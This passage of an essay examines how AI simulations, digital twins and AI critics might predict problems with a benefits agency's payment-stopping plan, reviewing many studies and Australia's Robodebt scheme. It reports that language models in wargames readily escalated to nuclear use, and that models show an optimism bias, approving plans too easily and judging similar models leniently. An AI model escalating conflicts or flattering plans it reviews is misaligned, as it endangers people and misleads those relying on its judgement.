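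Li and colleagues claim that the simulation was useful but not that it predicted anything. They could compare it only with a calm crowd going home, and frightened people may behave differently. They also did not test whether the changes would make anyone safer. The team could check the simulation against its own experience, dispute it when it looked wrong, and use it to justify a change in training. Li and colleagues think such simulations work best when the organisation can observe a routine version of the event and control what it might want to change. The benefits agency roughly qualifies, since it stops some payments every week.

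However, sixteen months is more than six times the eleven weeks the agency is giving up. Some of that time went into building the software, and a second simulation would presumably go faster, but people came to trust this one by watching a real ceremony and because staff noticed what was missing. An agency that had already built and tested its simulation could run a new order through it in minutes, but one that started on the morning of the exposé would have only an untested version.

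### Right results from the wrong causes

Matching past cases is weaker evidence of a simulation's reliability than it seems. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, point out that a simulation can reproduce a pattern without containing its real causes. They use the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers correctly, although most people do not multiply that way. This matters little if the aim is only to predict a pattern that continues. But a new plan changes some of the causes, so a simulation with the wrong causes can match every earlier case and still fail to predict the plan's results.

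Suppose the agency simulates last year's stopped payments, and the share of simulated claimants who appeal matches the real share. The models may have produced that match because their training data included appeal statistics, rather than by representing how a worried person decides whether to wait on hold. If the agency then stops 40,000 payments in a day and the phone lines jam, many real claimants may give up before they get through, while the simulated ones might keep appealing at last year's rate.

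Zhao and colleagues complain that many researchers instead measure believability, by asking people whether an agent's dialogue seems human. Language models write fluently, so they will often pass this test even when they don't behave as people would. The practical details of the simulated world probably matter more. Li and colleagues found this with the stadium. Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, found that simulated tenants matched real survey answers better when the models were given information about burdens such as cost and disruption as well as demographics.

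Military planners have long rehearsed crises in wargames, so researchers can compare how models and people play them. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed in particular actions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises the findings as showing that the models could be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario affected them significantly. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland with how governments acted in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015.

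Newer models are not obviously more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear-crisis games against one another, over more than 300 turns, and all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. The study had no human players, so it does not show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier set of wargames, and shows that two simple changes to the set-up substantially reduce escalation. Being able to make models calmer this easily is useful, but it is a problem for planners who want to predict what a real adversary would do. If two models give different predictions, at least one is wrong, and the gap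 between them gives a rough minimum for the error.

### The best-looking of a thousand plans

AI simulation lets planners run many more games than they could with people alone. The agency could therefore simulate many versions of its plan, with different thresholds, letters and timetables, and choose the one that comes out best. But choosing this way creates a problem even when the simulator has no overall bias.

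Suppose every version is worth nothing, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with standard deviation *s*, roughly the size of a typical error. Some versions will look good by luck, and the agency will choose the one that looks best. The more versions it tries, the better its choice will tend to look. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best-looking of 10 versions will appear to be worth about 1.5*s* on average, the best of 100 about 2.5*s*, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2*s*.

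James Smith and Robert Winkler named this *The Optimizer's Curse* in a 2006 paper. Even if each estimate is right on average, the winning plan's estimate will tend to be too high, because a plan can win either by being good or by having a large error in its favour. Errors can distort the choice only when they differ from plan to plan. For example, a game master that underestimates how many people ignore letters will overrate every version that relies on one. Running each version 500 times averages out random variation between runs but does not remove this kind of error.

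Much larger searches have already been built. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search over combinations of 31 measures against political manipulation by AI, of which there are just over two billion. The search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best combinations and mixes them to make new ones. To score a combination, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if those measures were in force, and a model aligned with ordinary people's ratings rated how severe and widespread the harm now seemed. The algorithm then weighed this against the cost of the measures and how much the public wanted them.

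Barnett and colleagues say their scores reflect *perceived* rather than actual harm reduction, and they offer the results as a starting point for deliberation. The distinction matters more as the search gets larger. The figures for independent plans do not carry over directly, because combinations that share measures will also share errors, but a search this wide still has many chances to find a policy that seems effective in a story and does little in practice.

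The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards what plans of that kind are normally worth:

corrected value = *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

Here *x* is the simulator's estimate, *m* is the average true value of such plans, *t* is the standard deviation of their true values, and *s* is again the standard deviation of the simulator's error. If the simulator is very accurate, *w* is close to 1 and the formula barely changes the estimate, but if its errors are large, *w* is close to 0 and the agency should mostly ignore the estimate.

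As an invented example, suppose fraud drives are worth £0 on average, net of the harm they do, with a standard deviation of £1 million, and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of £2 million. Then *w* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

| Plans simulated | Apparent value of the best one | Its true value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £3.4 million | £0.7 million |
| 100 | £5.6 million | £1.1 million |
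| 1,000 | £7.2 million | £1.4 million |

Searching still helps, since the chosen plan is better than average. But simulating 1,000 plans instead of 100 adds £1.6 million to the chosen plan's apparent value and only about £0.3 million to its true value. A simulator with half the error could get £1.1 million from just 10 plans, so halving the error would help the agency about as much as simulating ten times as many plans.

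The correction needs numbers the agency may not have. Estimating *m* and *t* requires measurements of what earlier plans achieved, and estimating *s* requires past comparisons of the simulator's predictions with real results. The spread between runs can't be used to estimate *s*, because 500 runs can give similar results that are all wrong.

If every plan has the same *s*, shrinking the estimates does not change which plan ranks first, though it may show that even the top plan is not worth carrying out. But an unfamiliar plan will probably have a larger *s*, which can change the order. For example, with the same *m* and *t*, the simulator's estimate of £3 million for a familiar plan, with an error of £1 million, shrinks to £1.5 million. Its estimate of £5 million for an unfamiliar plan, with an error of £3 million, shrinks to £0.5 million.

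Another remedy is to measure the winning plan again by an independent method. The new measurement played no part in the choice, so there is no reason to expect it to be too high. Slow execution provided such a measurement automatically, because what happened to the first week's claimants would be new evidence about the chosen plan. The agency could use a second AI simulator instead, but only if it makes different mistakes. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second will still overrate the best of 100 worthless plans by about 1.25*s*.

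### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The agency could ask someone to find fault with the plan instead of simulating events. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a simple way to do this, called the *premortem*. The leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and the leader then reads them out so that the team can fix the plan. This gives people who would hesitate to criticise the boss's idea a chance to show their intelligence by explaining why it failed.

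Klein's 2007 article *Performing a Project Premortem* says that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. It cites *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Many people have repeated the figure, but the paper's experiments do not support it in that form, because they measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. People gave more reasons when they took the outcome as certain, and it made little difference whether the event lay in the past or the future. Telling people that a plan has failed and asking them why is therefore a good way to get a longer list of reasons, though the list may not include the real problem.

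Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins later tested the premortem itself with 178 people assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing pros and cons. This might be valuable for the head of an agency, but only if they were more confident than the plan justified.

A premortem, like appointing a devil's advocate, makes criticism an assigned task. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, worked with Keith Brown and John Rogers to compare assigned and sincere criticism. Groups discussed a problem with either a member who sincerely disagreed or one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already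 held. Hearing someone act out the other side can easily make people feel they have considered it.

Assigned criticism is still better than none. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that heard only an expert's recommendation.

An AI told to attack the plan is an assigned critic, and the head knows it would have defended the plan just as fluently if asked. A caseworker who tells the head that the order is wrong takes a personal risk, which is some evidence that the caseworker believes it. The agency could get slightly closer to sincere dissent by asking the AI for its verdict without telling it which side to take. An objection would then be more informative, but so would approval, and there is evidence that models approve too easily. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026)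 tested whether models could spot unsound ideas before anyone spent time on them. They used 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. They found a persistent optimism bias in current models.

AI clearly adds speed and breadth. In twenty minutes, the agency could run fifty premortems, each from a different person's viewpoint, such as a payroll clerk, a tribunal judge, a landlord or a claimant who cannot read well, and have the AI check each suspected flaw against the records. Few agencies could gather fifty such people in a morning, and some of them would not want to tell the agency's head what they thought.

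### Fifty critics with the same blind spots

Adding AI critics catches more flaws only if the critics miss different ones. Suppose each critic misses a given flaw 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, five critics will all miss it about 1 time in 400 (0.3⁵). If they all have the same blind spots, five critics will miss it 30 per cent of the time, as often as one would.

Language models' errors seem far from independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that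 models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. An agency that has one AI draft a plan and a similar one review it should therefore expect the review to be too lenient.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers and may not apply to flaws in a plan. Human reviewers also share blind spots, particularly if they trained and work together. But the caseworkers, the claimants and the landlord each know things the others don't, because the plan affects them in different ways. Giving one model fifty roles changes what it focuses on without adding the experience of fifty people.

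### Which objections matter?

An AI can easily produce fifty objections to an order. If three of them are serious and the head reads only the first five on a randomly sorted list, the chance of seeing at least one serious objection is about 28 per cent. A useful critic must therefore also judge which objections matter, or which of two plans is better.

The evidence that models can do this is poor. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Other researchers'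 scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Even that 60 per cent may overstate the model's ability. With 92 pairs, the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models. By the same arithmetic as for the simulated plans, the best of nineteen independent random guessers would score about 60 per cent on average. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability, but every other model scored within the range of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, so general capability does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

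The right answers in TASTE are researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which Baig and colleagues' schedule confirms, and that the models used few tokens and had no web search. A critic that could investigate for an hour might do better.

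Showing the same two proposals in the opposite order moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it chose correctly in only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few to prove much, but a head of agency comparing plans is also choosing between answers to the same question. If the question is how to stop fraudulent payments fastest, a model that gives too much weight to answering it would favour stopping all 40,000 today.

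### What a critic would find in the benefits plan

An AI critic would probably find the double-pay error. Over a full year of records, the rule will catch everyone who is paid every four weeks and has honestly declared a normal month's wages. A critic with access to the payroll data could count them within minutes. The problem is also well documented. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against the government in a case about claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people, who were sometimes paid two months' wages in one assessment period. A model that has read about that case would only need to connect it to the rule.

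It should also find that claimants get no warning or hearing before they lose their money, that 40,000 letters will produce more calls than the agency can answer, and that some claimants have children or are seriously ill. These are standard objections to this sort of scheme, and the critic has an advantage over a caseworker because no caseworker sees all 40,000 files.

An AI would be more likely to miss what nobody has written down. Perhaps staff in one office type weekly wages into the monthly box because the old software rejects anything else. The AI might see that this office has four times as many flagged claimants as the others, but it could easily mistake this for a local fraud ring. Or perhaps the code that stops a claimant's benefit also stops the rent that the agency pays directly to some landlords, which everyone in the payments team learned from a mistake three years ago.

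Showing people a simulation may draw out some of this knowledge, as it did in the graduation study. The university's staff knew that families come to graduations, but nobody said so until they saw a simulation without any. The benefits agency could show its own simulation to a dozen caseworkers and ask what looks wrong. That would take an afternoon instead of eleven weeks, though the agents would have to wait for the caseworkers to finish.

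## Predicting what affected people will object to

A few caseworkers can point out what looks wrong with a plan, but over eleven weeks the benefits agency would also have heard from the claimants. Through their calls and appeals, it would have learned who objected, to what, and how strongly. Whether AI can predict this on the morning of the order is a factual question, separate from whether a predicted objection should count for as much as one that a claimant actually makes.

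### Imitating one person at a time

The most ambitious method uses *digital twins*, language models that each receive one real person's data and answer new questions as that person would. In principle, the agency could show its letter to 40,000 twins and collect their reactions within minutes.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The real people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answer twice, and a twin can hardly match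 a person's answers more closely than the person does.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, the interview twins were 0.83 times as accurate as people's own repeated answers, or 0.86 times when the twins also had survey data. In the current version, which uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, twins with both kinds of data matched the person's answer 72.8 per cent of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the ratio is now about 0.92.

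These ratios make the twins look better than they are. Predicting the most common answer for every participant would score 59.3 per cent, which is 0.75 of people's own consistency. Twins that had only demographic facts such as age and race scored barely more, at 60.4 per cent. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between 59.3 per cent and people's own consistency of 79.5 per cent the best twins close, which is about two-thirds. That is still a good result, since the model had no access to other participants' answers to those questions.

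Some of this success simply comes from information in the interviews. Participants directly answer about one in ten of the survey questions there, even though the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview. For about another four in ten, the interviews contain clues the model can reason from. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

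For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices, and published the answers so that anyone could build digital twins from them. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by a sixth of the range, so it scores 83.3 per cent. When people answered questions again, their answers averaged 81.7 per cent against their earlier ones. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the twins averaged 71.7 per cent and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

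A benefits agency's records of wages, addresses and household details are more like the demographic facts that helped so little than like a two-hour interview. Interviewing all 40,000 claimants would take 80,000 hours of their time, and if the agency has a claimant on the phone, it can ask what they think of the order. A more practical plan would be to interview a thousand claimants in advance and reuse their twins for each new order. The interviews could also be shorter, since deleting 80 per cent of each transcript reduced the accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview twins only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

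### Close answers in the wrong order

Twins do much worse on unfamiliar questions, which would include any about an order to stop 40,000 payments. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, a team based mainly at Columbia University, invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and misinformation. They registered 164 outcomes in advance and put the same questions to the twins.

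| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Correlation here measures how well the twins put people in order on a given question. A score of 1 would mean the twins' answers tracked the differences between people perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship. Peng and colleagues compare their result of about 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence. The 500 answers improved the correlation somewhat, but raised accuracy over the demographic facts by only 0.002, which could easily be chance.

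Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low, as some invented answers from four claimants show. Each claimant rates how strongly they would object to three things the agency might do, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strongly). The twin's answer is in brackets.

| | Priya | Tom | Grace | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the payment without warning | 7 (6) | 5 (6) | 6 (7) | 6 (6) |
| A phone interview with an investigator | 3 (4) | 5 (4) | 4 (4) | 4 (5) |
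| Having to send in payslips | 2 (2) | 2 (1) | 1 (2) | 3 (2) |

No twin is ever off by more than one point, and the average accuracy is 0.875. Each person's answers to the three questions also correlate well with their twin's, at between 0.89 and 0.97, because everyone objects more to losing money than to sending in payslips. But when we compare the four people on any one question, the correlation is exactly zero. The agency would learn from the twins that claimants dislike sudden stops, which it could have guessed, but not that Priya minds the most and Tom the least.

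Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with several newer models on the Twin-2K-500 data. The models were 68 to 72 per cent accurate. Correlations were medium to large across each person's answers, but mostly below 0.30 across people on a single question.

Suppose the agency wants to find the 4,000 claimants (a tenth of the total) who would object most strongly, so that staff can check their files first. It picks the 4,000 whose twins object most. If the twins' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with the claimants' own, and both follow a bell curve, the agency would find about 690 of the right people, compared with 400 if it picked at random.

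The twins were not much better at predicting a group's average reaction. They missed it by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error from asking ten people chosen at random. An agency might therefore do about as well by phoning ten randomly chosen claimants, which would take a morning.

Part of the problem is that people's earlier answers are a weak guide to their answers to new questions. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on real people's answers to each new question, together with their 500 earlier answers. Even when trained on 650 people, its predictions for everyone else had a correlation below 0.29 with their actual answers. The twins did about as well as this model did when trained on 180 people, without needing anyone to answer the new question first. That is useful to a researcher who cannot reach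 any participants, but less useful to an agency that can contact everyone affected.

### Distortions that would hide objections

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins differed systematically from people in five ways, most of which would matter to the benefits agency.

The twins were too alike, with answers that varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. They also relied on stereotypes, in that their answers were closer still to those of twins given only demographic facts. Finally, they were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or political views far from the centre. Many benefit claimants have low incomes, so average accuracy across the whole population probably overstates how well the twins would represent them. Richer data may help, since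 Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys together reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

The twins' answers also showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts' answers did, and were less likely to describe targeted advertising as an invasion of privacy. Such twins might well underestimate how much claimants resent an automated decision about their income.

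Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to be right when people were wrong. A simulated claimant would probably understand the letter, notice the deadline and file a sensible appeal, whereas a real one might ring in a panic about the wrong payment. Interviews did not fix this. In Park and colleagues' study, twins with richer data were no better at predicting what people did in games with real money, and objecting is also an action, one that takes time and trouble.

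In a standard hypothetical scenario about whether to take a vaccine, roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent among twins built on five different models.

### Six hundred and forty simulated Koreans

An agency without detailed data could instead invent *personas*, fictional people who match the real population in age, sex, education and so on. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the South Korean university KAIST, tested whether such personas' opinions match those of real people. The team asked 640 Korean personas, whose profiles included a short life story, eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two options.

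Across demographic groups, the share of personas choosing an option differed from the share of real respondents by an average of 29 percentage points. When asked about support for families, 56 per cent of real respondents preferred tax breaks to cash, but only 11 per cent of personas did. Almost every persona preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave pay, while real respondents split 61 to 39. Adding the life stories did not change the average gap, and a newer model, GPT-6-sol, matched the real responses no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

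The personas also did no better than chance at predicting who would hold a view. When the survey showed one group favouring an option more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

Jang and colleagues then had the personas debate in groups of six, three on each side. Each persona spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything said so far. The debates looked convincing. The personas replied to one another and gave reasons, and 35 to 50 per cent of them changed sides.

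To test whether the personas were persuading one another, the researchers reran the debates, letting each persona see only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups' average balance of opinion ended up nearly the same as in the original debates, so most of the apparent persuasion did not require anyone else's arguments. Other speakers had a small effect in individual groups, mainly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start. When the first-round prompt included the persona's own side, far fewer personas changed sides, and with GPT-6-sol none did.

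For the benefits agency, this casts doubt on any simulation of how complaints would spread. Simulated claimants might grow angrier over several rounds of online discussion, and the agency could mistake that for a prediction that real claimants will make each other angrier.

### A real debate about two reactors

South Korea offers a rare chance to compare a simulated debate with a real one. In 2017 the government suspended work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and held a *deliberative poll*, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they study and discuss a question. According to the Associated Press' *South Koreans recommend gov't complete 2 nuclear reactors* (2017), the panel of 471 voted by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to resume construction, although a little over half still wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power.

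Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who answered the poll's first survey. Each agent had a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. This table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After reading both sides | After discussion |
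|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel's views hardly changed during its three-day discussion. All six models' debates ended with a majority for halting construction, so a government relying on any of them would have expected the wrong verdict. Every model correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly, so the models did not lack information about the case. Changing the plant's name did not bring the results noticeably closer to the real panel's.

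The agents did well at comparing groups. Where the real survey showed a difference of more than five points between two groups, such as supporters of different parties, each model put the groups in the right order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons, and two models got all 21 right. This is much better than the personas did on the other policy questions, perhaps because people have written so much about who supports nuclear power. An agency might likewise expect a simulation to pick up well-known divisions among its claimants, even if it gets the size of each side wrong.

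The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The real panel heard from experts and could question them, while the agents had two short paragraphs and a few rounds of brief remarks. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning. These limits might account for some of the errors, but the thinner information and discussion cannot explain those in the first column, where five of the six models were significantly wrong before anyone had read or discussed anything.

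The agents also responded little to one another. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol agents an unattributed argument against their position, about 75 per cent switched sides. When the same argument was attributed to another participant, only 18 per cent did.

### Why rare and unexpected objections disappear

When simulated answers cluster together, they include the majority's view but tend to omit the others. In a group of claimants, for example, 60 per cent might object mainly that they cannot pay the rent, 38 per cent that they have done nothing wrong, and 2 per cent that the agency has sent the letter to a home they fled because of a violent partner. If the model gives the most likely answer for each person, every simulated claimant will object about the rent. If the agency's whole list had this mix of objections, the simulation would miss 800 people whom the letter puts in danger.

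Jang and colleagues measured this effect. On questions with eight or nine options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same top two options 4 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 per cent for two GPT-6-sol personas. The researchers tried to correct this on the two-option questions by making the model draw its answers more randomly, but the average gap from real opinion did not shrink.

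Bunching also removes the strongest feelings. In Park and colleagues' study, the answers of twins given only demographic facts had 0.70 times the spread of people's answers, and those of twins given interviews and surveys had 0.87 times the spread. Suppose anger about the order follows a bell curve, and claimants go to the newspaper if they are more than two standard deviations angrier than average. About 910 of the 40,000 claimants would go. A simulation with the right average but 0.70 times the spread would predict about 86, and one with 0.87 times the spread would predict about 430. A fairly modest loss of variety can therefore make a simulation miss more than half of the people the agency most needs to know about.

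Other evidence supports this. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read real people's social-media posts and then fill in a personality questionnaire on their behalf. The models, which are now old, did better for people near the middle of each trait and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes.

An objection can also be unexpected without being rare. The official question in the Shin-Kori poll was whether to finish building the reactors. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, analysed the final survey and highlighted a response they called unexpected, about the government's treatment of people living near the reactors. A simulation that offers only two options, resume or halt, cannot produce a third concern, however well it models public opinion.

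Real random samples have a similar weakness when a plan hurts a few people most. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the actual poll for giving too little consideration to people living near the plant. The benefits agency's task is easier because it has a list of everyone whose payment it means to stop, though it has no list of the landlords, children and carers who depend on that money.

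### Will better twins solve the problem?

Defenders of these methods argue that they are new and can still improve a great deal. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) list five difficulties, including lack of diversity and models' tendency to be too agreeable, and consider all of them tractable. They suggest using richer data about each person, training models on results from social science, and asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert would instead of playing the person. The last idea seems especially promising for predicting objections, since companies train their models to be pleasant assistants, which makes them poor at playing a furious claimant.

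They also point to a study of 70 experiments on representative US samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. An average effect is the difference a change makes to a group, such as how many more people complain when a letter gives no reason. The agency could use such predictions to choose between two versions of its letter, but it should be more careful about using them to decide how many call-centre staff it needs. Park and colleagues' best twins ranked the effects in five experiments almost perfectly, but typically predicted effects about five times too large.

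The best result for telling individuals apart comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann, who built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Their best versions reached 78.8 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.59. In the earlier example, that correlation would let the agency find about 1,500 of the 4,000 strongest objectors instead of 690. The data are also encouraging because the survey was not designed for making twins and resembles the miscellaneous records that organisations already keep. However, the twins were tested on held-out questions from the same survey, which is probably easier than predicting how someone will react to an event unlike anything they have described.

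Wang and colleagues are less hopeful about progress. They found that newer models and richer data improved some aspects of performance but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher needs to ask. Asking some real people and correcting the twins accordingly can reduce errors in the average, but it cannot supply missing information about individuals. If we shuffled the twins' answers at random among the claimants, the average and the spread would stay the same, but the agency would know nothing about any particular person.

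So the defenders are probably right that twins will improve, and interviews have already improved them substantially. But the progress has come mainly from learning more about each person, which takes that person's time. It is much less clear that better models have helped, and model development is the part that AI companies can speed up.

### Listing objections instead of counting them

Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated debates should not stand in for the public, but they leave open using AI to list arguments and perspectives for people to examine. Over a debate, the average number of distinct reasons each of their agents gave rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and about three-quarters of the agents ended up giving reasons for both sides. Anthis and colleagues similarly think simulations are ready for exploratory work, where raising an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding false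 alarms.

A simulation can list claimants' objections much more easily than it can represent the claimants, which requires giving each objection to the right people in the right proportions. An objection only has to appear once to make the list. If one simulated claimant in 500 mentions a letter sent to a violent partner's address, the simulation has badly underestimated the problem, but the agency now knows to check for it. The agency can also ask directly for unusual objections, which would distort a measure of opinion. It may not need a debate, since the personas who could not read each other's contributions justified their views at least as well as those who could.

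Nobody has tested whether such lists contain the objections that real people would make. Jang and colleagues could not test this because the surveys they used recorded people's opinions but not their reasons. A list also doesn't reliably show how many people hold each objection, and the evidence that models are poor at judging which criticisms matter applies here too. The head of the agency could receive fifty plausible objections and still not know whether the one about the violent partner applies to eight claimants or eight hundred.

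Records could answer that question, if the agency notes which claimants have asked it to hide their address. For many other questions, someone would have to ask the claimants. If the agency rang 200 of the 40,000 claimants at random, it would have an 87 per cent chance of reaching at least one who holds any given objection shared by 1 per cent of them. Claimants can also raise objections that no human or AI had put on the list. But they would still be guessing how they would react, because none of them would have missed a payment yet.

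## What an objection does when a person makes it

Suppose AI could predict every objection perfectly, which today's models come nowhere near doing. By one o'clock on the day of the order, the head of the benefits agency would have 40,000 complaints, exactly as the claimants would have made them over the next eleven weeks. If objections are valuable only for what the agency learns from them, it would then have everything it needs. If something were still missing, better AI could not supply it, because the predictions would already be perfect.

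### Five years of objections to Robodebt

Australia has tried something close to the agency's order. The Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, searched automatically for people who had been overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview. The system divided the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, evenly among the fortnights it covered. If the fortnightly average was more than a person could earn while receiving the full benefit, and the person did not explain the discrepancy, the system raised a debt.

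By law, though, benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. Australia's financial year runs from July to June, so averaging assigns the student A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the thirteen when the student earned nothing. Honest claims for those thirteen fortnights can then turn into a debt.

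Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files with discrepancies a year. From September 2016, the department that ran the scheme sent 20,000 notices a week.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) collects warnings that public servants gave, and the Commission's overview describes many others.

| When | Who objected | What happened next |
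|---|---|---|
| November 2014 to January 2015 | Lawyers and policy staff in the department responsible for benefits policy | Officials left averaging out of the proposal for Cabinet and wrote that it needed no new law |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, who told her superiors that the method created false debts | The department launched the full online scheme in September |
| December 2016 | Recipients, journalists and the Australian Council of Social Service | The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and later resumed it |
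| By mid-2018 | Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals | The department corrected individual debts and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors, in a draft opinion | Nobody finalised the opinion or acted on it |
| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton, in the Federal Court | The department recalculated her debt as nil |
| November 2019 | Deanna Amato, in the Federal Court | The government stopped relying on averaging alone and settled, and the court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt |

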